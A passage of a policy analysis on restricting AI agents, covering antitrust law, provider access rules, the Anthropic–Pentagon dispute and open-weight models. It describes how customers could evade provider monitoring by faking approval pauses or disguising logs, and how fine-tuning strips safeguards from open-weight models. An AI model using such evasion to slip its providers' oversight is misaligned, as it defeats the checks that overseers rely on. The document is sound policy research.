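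The objection about newcomers is serious because cartel economics partly supports it. An agreement to restrict AI agents needs a limit on newcomers to last, but that limit would also protect the incumbents' profits. A regulator cannot easily tell whether the companies want the limit to preserve the agreement or to protect their profits.

Independent experts mostly took positions between those of Amodei and his critics. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust specialists whether an agreement to slow or coordinate new capabilities needs special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. One noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another warned that if officials began weighing safety against competition, they would soon have to weigh many other social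 goals too.

### Forms that carry less risk

Guidance is the easiest form to obtain. A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge it. General guidance is thin. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) complains that the agencies withdrew their guidelines on competitor collaboration without replacing them, although a rewrite is under way. Guidance also binds only the agencies, so a favorable letter would not have stopped private plaintiffs such as the subscribers who sued in September.

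A standards body can go further. It might define how much a system may do without a person's approval, publish a test, and leave each company to decide whether to comply. Banks, insurers or public purchasers could then require the standard, each for its own reasons. One of the Chamber's experts thought such a body could address safety within existing law. But the process has to be fair. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that makers of steel electrical conduit could be liable under antitrust law for packing a standards meeting with new members to vote down a competing plastic product.

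A rule under state supervision has firmer protection. Under the "state action" doctrine, private parties are immune from federal antitrust law if a US state has clearly adopted a policy of displacing competition and actively supervises their conduct. The supervision requirement is strict. North Carolina's dental board, made up mostly of practising dentists, ordered non-dentists to stop whitening teeth, and in 2015 the Supreme Court denied it immunity because no state official supervised the decision. A committee of AI developers that was a state body only in name would probably be denied immunity for the same reason.

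Congress could go further and pass an exemption, which would also block private lawsuits. It has done so for some sharing of information about cyber threats, which Lawfare suggests as a model for AI safety. The existing law on joint research offers less protection. It guarantees that registered ventures are judged under the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual loss. But an exemption would only permit companies to agree, and those that stayed out could go on selling agents.

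A law that directly restricted agents would bind everyone in the market, and obeying it would not be a conspiracy. Companies may also lobby for one together, since antitrust law protects joint petitions to the government. Even the subscribers in the California case accept this. In a passage quoted by The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, Amodei called regulation the most effective method because it also covers companies unwilling to cooperate. His follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes principles for legislation and lists steps that Anthropic has taken voluntarily, neither of which depends on an agreement between rivals.

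European law leaves more room for a private agreement. In 2000, the European Commission approved an agreement among washing-machine makers to stop producing and importing their least efficient models. It reasoned that buyers would recover the higher price through lower electricity bills and that everyone would benefit from less pollution. The electricity savings were easy to calculate, but AI developers who agreed not to sell agentic systems would have to prove the value of preventing a catastrophe that might never have happened.

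### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Voluntary restraint has held at least once in a fast-moving science. In July 1974, a group led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The first kind would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make new toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. By Berg's later account, scientists everywhere complied. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments. In 1976, the National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into guidelines and made following them a condition of its grants.

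The moratorium met most of the conditions for a working agreement. Any molecular biologist could recognise the two forbidden experiments, and few laboratories had mastered the technique. Monitoring took almost no effort, because scientists gained from an experiment mainly by publishing it, which would reveal the breach. A violator risked its reputation with the colleagues and public funders it depended on. Laboratories also gave up little by complying, because the pause lasted only seven months, most other research continued, and nobody had a product to withdraw.

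Few of these conditions hold for agents. A developer can earn money from an agent without publishing anything, and can use one internally without telling anybody. No public funder can cut off a company that raises money from investors and customers. There is also no obvious equivalent of Asilomar, a date by which everyone expects to resume under better rules. Developers could create a similar endpoint by agreeing to pause one kind of agent until a particular test exists, which would restrict them much less than a permanent ban.

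Restraint in biology came under pressure as the potential rewards grew. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing a Harvard group to clone the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved carrier. The NIH guidelines did not bind private companies that took no federal money, but one such company, the newly founded Genentech, followed them voluntarily. In *Nature* in 2008, Berg advised scientists at public institutions to settle the rules for a new technology early, because he thought it would be too late once corporate scientists dominated the field.

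## Access rules set by model providers

A provider can restrict its own customers without its rivals' consent, because antitrust law generally lets a company decide alone what to sell and on what terms. A provider that keeps its model on its own computers can therefore make non-agentic use a condition of access. Since 2020, providers have imposed related conditions at least three times, though never a ban on agents as such.

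### What a provider can control and see

Outside software usually reaches a model through an API. Each request contains text and a key that identifies the customer's account, and the provider returns the model's output and charges for it. The provider can set rules at several points in this exchange.

The easiest way for a provider to start restricting agentic use is through its contract with customers. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), for example, forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions without human review in areas such as credit, employment and medicine. A provider could add a clause requiring a person to approve every action. Breaking that clause would be grounds for closing the customer's account, but someone would first have to detect the breach.

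A provider that reviews products before launch can examine the customer's software as well as the requests it sends. But the reviewer sees only one version, and the customer can remove an approval step from the software a day later.

A provider can also withhold tool calling. With this feature, the customer lists the functions its software can run, and the model returns a request for one of them in a fixed format. Without it, the customer can still describe the commands in ordinary text and have the software pick them out of the reply, as the invoice program does. Withholding the feature would therefore make agents less reliable but would not prevent customers from building them. The provider has more control over tools that run on its own computers, such as a hosted web browser, because it can switch those off.

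Rate limits cap how much a customer can use a model in a given period, and they mainly affect agents that run for hours. The invoice program needed only six calls to the model, about as many as a short conversation, so a limit strict enough to stop it would also stop ordinary chat.

A provider that monitors requests can often tell that a customer is running a scaffold, but it can't tell whether a person approves each step. The provider runs the model, so it receives the invoice program's whole log with every request, including the goal, each command and its result. An undisguised agent is easy to recognise from this log. But the provider does not see the part of the program that executes the commands, because that part runs on the customer's machine. Suppose one version of the program waits for a person to approve each command and another does not. The two versions send the same text and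 differ only in timing, which the second can imitate by pausing for twenty seconds.

Monitoring also causes false alarms. Suppose 100 of a provider's 10,000 accounts run forbidden agents, and an automatic classifier catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the other accounts. It flags 90 violators and 99 innocent customers. Unless someone reviews each case, the provider will close the accounts of many people who did nothing wrong. A violator who loses an account can open another, unless the provider checks identities.

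### OpenAI's review of GPT-3 applications

OpenAI launched its first commercial product, an API for GPT-3, in June 2020, with much stricter conditions than it applies today. GPT-3 was a language model that continued whatever text a customer sent. OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) describes the system nine months later, when more than 300 applications were using the model. OpenAI reviewed every application before it went into production and required safety measures such as rate limits, user verification or a "human in the loop", a person who checks the model's output before it has any effect.

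OpenAI allowed chatbots with a clear business purpose but refused open-ended ones. It considered them too risky because people might become attached to them, misuse them or rely on them for medical or legal advice. In *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer complained that OpenAI had changed the rules halfway through a project and no longer allowed the product. A reply quoted the risks listed in OpenAI's documentation. Most concerned harmful text, but one was physical damage if a customer connected the model to machinery.

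The human-in-the-loop requirement came close to requiring non-agentic use, because it put a person between the model's output and the world. OpenAI removed the checks that enforced it in about a year. In November 2021, it dropped the waiting list for new developers but still reviewed applications before launch. From October 25, 2022, developers still had to submit their applications but could launch without waiting for approval. On November 9, OpenAI stopped requiring them to register applications at all. Three weeks later, it released ChatGPT, its own open-ended chatbot. The requirement had therefore been gone for months when OpenAI announced the end of pre-launch review in March 2023.

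OpenAI (2021) said that progress on safeguards had allowed it to end the waiting list, citing models that followed instructions better and a free content filter. According to the changelog in its usage policies, a combination of automated and manual monitoring replaced registration. Cost and competition probably also played a part, though neither document mentions them. Tens of thousands of developers were already building on the platform in March 2021. If 20,000 of them had each submitted one application per year, OpenAI would have had to decide on about 80 every working day.

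AI21, one of the two companies that wrote the 2022 deployment practices with OpenAI, let customers launch without approval and relied on a narrower rule instead. Its *Responsible use* prohibits customers from automatically posting the model's text anywhere that more than 100 people might see it. A customer can build a bot for a team's seven-person chat channel, but a Twitter bot is acceptable only if a person checks each tweet. A customer-service bot can talk to any number of people as long as it talks to each one separately.

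This rule was still in AI21's guidelines in August 2024, nearly two years after OpenAI ended its reviews. It is easier to enforce than a general requirement for human approval, because anyone can see a Twitter bot's posts and report them. But much of what agents now do is private. When an agent sends an email or buys a train ticket, the only outsider who sees it is the recipient or the seller, who may not know an agent was involved.

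OpenAI gave up little by being strict in 2020. GPT-3 was too unreliable to run for long without supervision, so few customers would have paid for agents built on it. The episode is better evidence of how much work review takes than of whether a company would turn away a large market. OpenAI could examine a few hundred products individually, but it had stopped trying to do so by the time it had a mass market.

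### Anthropic's subscriptions and OpenClaw

In 2026, Anthropic restricted agents that many of its customers were already running. OpenClaw is a free, open-source scaffold that the developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. It gives a language model lasting memory and access to tools, and users direct it through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. Many people ran it on Anthropic's model, Claude, through a flat-rate subscription costing up to $200 a month.

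On April 4, 2026, Anthropic stopped letting Claude subscribers use their plans to run OpenClaw, a third-party agent tool. Its terms had barred automated use of a subscription without its permission long before it enforced them against OpenClaw. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026), Anthropic had priced the plans for people who type a question and read the answer. An OpenClaw agent running for a full day could use between $1,000 and $5,000 worth of computing at API prices, and an estimated 135,000 copies were running. Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, said the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools" and that the company had to manage its capacity.

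Anthropic did not object to the agents themselves. Subscribers could keep running OpenClaw with Claude if they paid for what they used, through either an API key or a new "extra usage" charge. Claude Code, which is also an agent, remained part of the subscription. Steinberger accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its own closed product and then locking out open source. He had joined OpenAI in February, and OpenAI had promised to keep supporting OpenClaw. The gap between the subscription price and the cost of the computing is enough to explain Anthropic's decision, although the timing made some observers suspect a commercial motive.

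Higher prices effectively restricted some users. The Next Web reports that some faced bills 10 to 50 times higher than before, and that a typical task cost $0.50 to $2. At those prices, $200 a month buys 100 to 400 tasks. That is expensive for a hobbyist who leaves an agent running all day, but may be a minor expense for a business. A freelance writer who values an hour at more than $12 would still gain by paying $2 to avoid ten minutes of invoicing. A provider that wanted to end agentic use through prices would have to charge far more, which would also drive away customers who send as much text for other reasons, such as summarising long documents.

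This rule was easier for Anthropic to enforce than a ban on agents would be. Subscribers normally sign in through Anthropic's own apps, so requests from other software are easy to notice, as is heavy use all day and night. Customers with an API key are supposed to connect their own software, and an agent looks much like any other program that sends a lot of text.

OpenClaw's users could also switch providers easily, because the software works with models from several companies. The Next Web lists GPT-4o, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek alongside Claude. A user who switches models keeps the scaffold, the memory and the connected accounts, which make up most of the agent.

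### Anthropic's limits on military use

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began with a restriction on autonomy. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that allowed most military work but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The ban on lethal autonomous warfare resembles a non-agentic use rule limited to one purpose, because Claude could help an officer analyse a target but could not select and attack one without a person.

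Both limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In its commercial service, Anthropic can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. The government version of Claude only recorded risk scores, and Anthropic could see neither those scores nor the military's prompts. An Anthropic executive did question a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation, and the Pentagon later cited the conversation as a reason to distrust Anthropic.

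In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept these two. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Google and xAI accepted the "all lawful uses" clause and removed some restrictions from their models. OpenAI also accepted it for a new military platform, but supplied the ordinary ChatGPT with its usual safeguards.

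On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. Otherwise, he would designate the company a "supply chain risk" or compel it to comply under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. Amodei (2026) refused two days later in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He argued that the law had not caught up with AI surveillance. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital to national defence, but thought current models were too unreliable to control them. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, but it had not accepted.

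On February 27, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified systems (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon*). Sam Altman said the agreement contained the same two limits Anthropic had wanted.

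The published wording is weaker on weapons. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. But the contract permits all lawful purposes, and it bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026) notes that existing policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which is less than a ban. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the policies in force at signing, so the Pentagon cannot loosen the limit by changing them. On March 2, OpenAI added stronger language on surveillance that covers the deliberate monitoring of Americans through purchased data, which was Amodei's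 main example.

OpenAI also argued that its limits were easier to enforce. Its models would run only in the cloud, with safety software and classifiers that OpenAI operates and updates, and OpenAI staff with security clearances would be involved. OpenAI reasoned that a fully autonomous weapon needs a model on the device. Keeping the model in the cloud does not fully rule out such use, because a weapon with a working data link could take instructions from it there. OpenAI accepted looser wording than Anthropic had insisted on, but it kept some ability to check how the military used its model, which Anthropic lacked.

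The Pentagon has also tried to reduce what a provider's model can refuse. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document, released under a freedom of information request, that asks for "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected that language and that the document was a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.

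Hegseth had made the designation under two laws, and courts have reached opposite conclusions about its legality under each. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the district court in California struck down the designation under the narrower law, which requires a risk of sabotage by an adversary. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the broader law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that this law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

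This reasoning could affect any provider that restricts what its model does for the government. The majority treated Anthropic's use of training to shape Claude's behaviour as a form of manipulation that could deny the military a function it needs. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. A model trained to refuse to act without human approval might count as a risk for the same reason. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

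In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse argued that it would probably agree to a rehearing (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The exclusion from Pentagon work remains in force while the request is pending. In September, the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

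Even a complete victory would not restore Anthropic's limits, because Lin's ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose its supplier, and the Pentagon has many alternatives. Punto Informatico's *Il Pentagono vuole un modello più permissivo da OpenAI* reports later agreements with Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and the AI developer Reflection.

### From these cases to a ban on agents

In each case, customers who disliked a provider's rule could go elsewhere. If only one provider kept its model out of agents, many of those agents would run on another model instead. The restriction would have a larger effect if other providers made the same commitment, or if websites blocked agents. Even then, users could build agents on downloaded models, which no provider can cut off.

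Companies sometimes accept losses to keep a rule. Amodei says Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The cancelled Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, roughly 1% of what Anthropic expected to earn in 2026, which Kahn puts at $18 billion or more. The indirect losses may be much larger. Anthropic puts them in the billions, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, although no court has assessed the figure. Investors still bought $81 billion of its shares in November. But Anthropic was defending two narrow exceptions while still selling agents to everyone else. Under a ban on agents, it would have to give up Claude Code and much of the business those investors were paying for.

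None of the cases tested whether a provider could find customers who were trying to hide. Developers submitted their GPT-3 applications openly because they could not launch otherwise. OpenClaw's users had little reason to disguise their requests, since they could pay and carry on. If Anthropic had removed the paid option too, some would probably have rewritten their logs to look like ordinary documents or spread the work over several accounts. Finding violations was harder still in the military case, because Anthropic could not see the requests at all. Any provider that wants to sell to banks, hospitals or governments will face pressure to give up its view of their requests too, since these customers have good reasons to keep their data private.

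In *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, Brianna Rosen, who directs a technology policy programme at Oxford, argues that contracts cannot substitute for public rules on how the military uses AI. The same applies to commercial agents, where providers also compete with the customers they restrict. Anthropic, for example, cut off OpenClaw's flat-rate access while including its own agent in the same subscription. Providers could still help enforce a law on agents, since they already hold the account records, payment details and, in most cases, the logs that would reveal an agent.

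## Open-weight models and agents that users build themselves

A provider's access rules apply only to models that stay on its computers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters), anyone can copy them, and the developer can neither see how people use the copies nor take them back. Whoever downloads the model also decides what software to connect it to. How much this weakens a restriction to non-agentic use depends on how capable home-made agents can be, and on whether developers could publish models that answer questions well but make poor agents.

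### How little an agent needs

The invoice program needed only a few dozen lines of code, and a serious programming agent doesn't need many more. One example is mini-SWE-agent, a free scaffold by the researchers behind SWE-bench, a widely used test of programming agents. According to the project's *The minimal AI software engineering agent*, the agent itself is about 100 lines of Python, plus a little more to call the model and execute its commands.

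The developers of mini-SWE-agent test it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. In July 2025, it solved 65% of them using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic had reported 70% for the same model with a private scaffold, so the company's engineering added only about five points. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, mini-SWE-agent reached 74%. The maintainers of SWE-bench now run every model in this scaffold by default so that they can compare the models alone.

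The SWE-agent team explains why so little code is enough. When the team began, developers trained models mainly to chat, and a scaffold had to be complicated to get useful work out of them. By 2025, developers were training models specifically to work as programming agents, which moved much of the skill from the scaffold into the model. A ban on distributing scaffolds would therefore achieve little, because a programmer could rewrite 100 lines in an afternoon, and what developers train their models to do matters more than the scaffold.

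People who can't program can install OpenClaw, the scaffold whose users lost flat-rate access to Claude in April. United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* describes how it runs in the background on the user's computer, wakes at regular intervals, reads files, sends emails and operates the browser. Willison (2026) noted that within three months of its first version, 600 people had contributed code and 196,000 had starred the project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. By March 2, it had 247,000 stars, and programmers had made 47,700 copies to modify, according to The Next Web. The Chinese company Tencent built a platform for businesses on it.

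Stars measure interest more than use, so the estimate of 135,000 running copies in April is a better guide. That is about one copy for every 75 accounts that Meta's Muse had in October. Agents that people run themselves are common, but companies' own products reach far more users.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

Good scaffolds are free, so the quality of a home-made agent depends mostly on the model. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability score. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it found the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model had to score higher than the earlier model. Epoch AI thinks the true gap may be larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and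 the leading laboratories don't always release their best models.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a newer measurement, by which Kimi K3.1 Pro, the latest Kimi model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on December 3, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Other methods give longer lags. In the spring, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*).

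The lag seems to be longer on the extended tasks that matter most for agents. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On short cybersecurity tasks, it performed about as well as a closed model from February, but on longer ones it only matched a model from the previous November. In July, the British and American institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated attack against a company network. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The later steps are harder, so these averages probably understate the difference in ability.

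A restriction would make the lag between open-weight and closed models matter less to buyers. Today, a company that chooses an open-weight agent gives up a better closed one. If closed developers stopped selling agents, they would offer only chatbots, and an open-weight agent a few months behind the frontier would be the best agent on the market.

### American companies and Chinese models

Many companies have already switched to open-weight models for other reasons. On November 20, 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, Republican chairs of two US House committees, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and the delivery company DoorDash has deployed several Chinese model families.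 Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its main model on one from Moonshot.

*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes the report's evidence on scale, which comes from OpenRouter, an American service that passes customers' requests on to many models. In August, 60% of the American traffic it handled, measured in tokens (fragments of words), went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The chairs warn that this could greatly understate the total, because OpenRouter has no data on models that companies run on their own machines. But OpenRouter's customers shop around between models, so their habits may not be typical.

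Price is a large part of the appeal. American models cost up to 30 times as much per token. Tasks that cost OpenClaw's users $0.50 to $2 with Claude would cost roughly 2 to 7 cents at a thirtieth of the price, if the cheaper model needed no more tokens. A closed provider that tried to end agentic use by charging more would therefore send many customers to open-weight models.

The chairs make 12 recommendations, including banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and building up American open-weight alternatives. These measures are based on where a model comes from and don't limit what it does. A user can put a scaffold around an American open-weight model as easily as a Chinese one, so building up American alternatives would add to the supply of models for home-made agents.

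General limits on open-weight models would face strong opposition. When the White House hinted in July at a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models, Nvidia's Jensen Huang published a letter against restricting open models. By the end of that week, 235 companies, including Google and OpenAI, had signed it, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. If governments will not stop developers from publishing weights, the remaining option is to change what the weights can do.

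### Leaving out agentic training

After initial training on text, developers now reward models for completing tasks with many steps, such as changing a program until it passes its tests. The simplest way to publish a less agentic model would be to skip this later training.

This works only if other people can't easily add the training themselves. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) summarises earlier research as showing that the first stage of training gives a model its capabilities almost indiscriminately, while later training mostly makes them usable. Experiments with programming agents fit that description. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024), Jiayi Pan and colleagues started with an open-weight model from Alibaba that could write code but worked poorly as an agent, solving 7% of SWE-bench Verified. After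 they fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 491 records of agents at work, it solved 20.6%. In 2025, John Yang and colleagues trained a model of the same family and size on about 5,000 records produced with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it solved 40.2%.

These experiments tested agentic ability directly and suggest that a small amount of training can restore a good part of it. Only one group has to do this training, because it can publish the improved weights for everyone else. Companies can also train open-weight models on a larger scale. Anysphere further trained Moonshot's weights to make a programming model, Composer 2. The company says Composer 2 performs comparably to the top models from OpenAI and Anthropic (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). However, Moonshot had not tried to keep its model non-agentic, so Anysphere had a better starting point than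 it would have under a restriction.

Leaving out the training might still delay good agents. The 40.2% model remained well behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved about 62%. Programming is also an easy case, because automatic tests show which attempts succeeded and so which records are worth learning from. No such test exists for negotiating a contract. But developers would have to want the delay, and Moonshot has little reason to. @IT reports that Kimi K3 often comes first on benchmarks of long-running agents, which is a large part of its appeal to buyers.

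### Filtering the training data

A developer can also remove material before training begins, so that the model never learns the unwanted ability. The strongest evidence for this approach comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to keep models from learning biology that might help someone make a weapon. They compiled a list of suspicious terms, such as "pathogen", and removed every document that contained at least two of them, about 8% of the documents in the main training set. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on what was left.

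The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects and much worse on the dangerous biology. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the missing material, as an attacker would. The models withstood up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had.

The attacks took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost around $100 at a rental price of $3 per chip per hour. O'Brien and colleagues expect an attacker's main obstacle to be getting good data. The harmless substitute they used for weapons knowledge came from a project that had spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests.

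Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology, a neighbouring field. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to cutting computing power by a factor of about 30. Filtering had more effect on larger models, which is encouraging because the models that matter for a restriction are hundreds of times larger than the ones tested.

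Neither experiment measured agentic ability. O'Brien and colleagues skipped the usual training in following instructions, since their models only had to answer single questions. They did find that when a question came with a passage containing the answer, the filtered models could use it. This weakness matters for agents because a scaffold can supply information in the same way, by searching the web and adding the results to the log.

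### Why planning is harder to remove than facts

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that a model can learn only from a small share of its training documents. It seems to work less well for general tendencies such as toxic language, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. A model can also learn planning from many kinds of text. Recipes, repair manuals, court judgments, novels and email threads all show people who want something, meet an obstacle and try something else. A filter that searches for suspicious terms could not separate these texts from the rest.

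A model also needs some ability to plan to predict such texts well. When the invoice program's first email failed, the model could predict the next command only by working out which action would get the invoice delivered. Any model that makes such predictions reliably can supply an agent's next step, even if nobody trained it to act.

Removing this ability would also ruin the AI advisers that the restriction is supposed to leave on sale. A filter that removes medical knowledge can leave most of biology intact, because a model can explain how cells divide without knowing how to treat a patient. But if a writer asks an adviser how to get a publisher to pay, a useful answer is a plan that a scaffold could also carry out: find the agreed fee, send an invoice, and write again after 30 days. Scientist AI's designers accept this, since they aim to keep goals out of the model but not the ability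 to predict what a person with a goal would do.

A narrower filter might remove what agents need to know about their tools, such as the commands that control a computer or the formats that websites expect. A model without this knowledge would operate software poorly, but it would also be much less useful to programmers who only want advice. A scaffold could also supply much of the missing knowledge by pasting public manuals into the log.

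A model may plan well enough to know what to do next in almost every situation and still lose track of a job that takes hundreds of steps. Training on completed tasks probably improves reliability on long jobs a good deal, so omitting that training should weaken agents more than filtering would.

### Training against later fine-tuning

A third approach is to leave the ability in place and try to make a safeguard permanent. A developer could train a model to refuse when the text looks like a scaffold's log, then make that refusal hard to remove. One way to do this is to repeatedly simulate an attacker's fine-tuning and adjust the model's parameters so that the refusal survives it.

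Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how well safeguards of this general kind last in *TamperBench*. They used nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, including five versions of one model that other researchers had hardened. For each pairing of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test by no more than 10%. They rated answers to dangerous requests from 0 (a refusal or useless reply) to 1 (full, specific and convincing help). Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack.

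The same researchers point out that developers of these defences often report resistance to thousands of steps of fine-tuning, but in tests by outsiders the best defence withstood only several hundred. Researchers are still working on stronger methods, for example in *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), and *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why such defences erode under continued training. CAISI (2026) notes in its assessment of GLM-5.2 that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well these resist manipulative prompts.

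*TamperBench* measured whether models refuse harmful requests, not whether they refuse to act as agents. Refusal to act as an agent would probably be easier to remove, because anyone can generate records of agents doing ordinary work by running another agent, while material for teaching a model about weapons is scarce and expensive. Companies might even remove the safeguard accidentally. In *Deep Ignorance*, one of the leading defences quickly stopped working after researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, and fine-tuning a model on a company's own documents could have the same effect.

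### Whether leakage ends the restriction

If people can still turn published models into agents, a single capable model might be enough to end the restriction. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that brought Anthropic to more than $65 billion in annual revenue. Businesses wouldn't need to run these models themselves, because hosting companies already rent them out. Developers that kept to the restriction would lose customers every month until, as in the repeated game, complying was no longer profitable.

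Some harms also need only one agent. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment from October in which GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users. A criminal could do the same even if every large company obeyed the restriction.

The opposite view is that the restriction could survive a leak because most economic activity goes through companies that have something to lose. A bank that ran forbidden agents would risk its insurance, its suppliers' support and its legal position, and its employees and auditors would know. The House investigation shows that officials can easily reach such companies, since Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash all provided information through written submissions, documents or briefings. DoorDash described treating a model's "proposed actions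 as untrusted" and relying on several overlapping safeguards, as a company might if it expects to be held responsible for its software. Officials can also find hosting companies, which many users would depend on because running Kimi K3 on a local machine is impractical, according to @IT.

Open-weight agents may also be less attractive than their benchmark scores suggest. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open models with similar scores, especially as assistants to office workers who keep giving them new problems. A company would gain less from breaking a rule against agents if its open-weight agent often needed human help.

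But this argument assumes that there is a rule to break. If developers merely agreed among themselves to stop selling agents, a bank that put a scaffold around an open-weight model would break no rule, and its insurer would have no new reason to object. Nor would the bank be breaking a provider's terms of use, which bind only that provider's customers. Fear of losing insurance or legal cover can therefore deter companies from using agents only if a law or an insurer's own conditions apply to them. Even then, enforcement would be imperfect, because outsiders can't always tell which model a product uses. Anysphere, for example, released Composer 2 before disclosing that it was built on a Chinese model.

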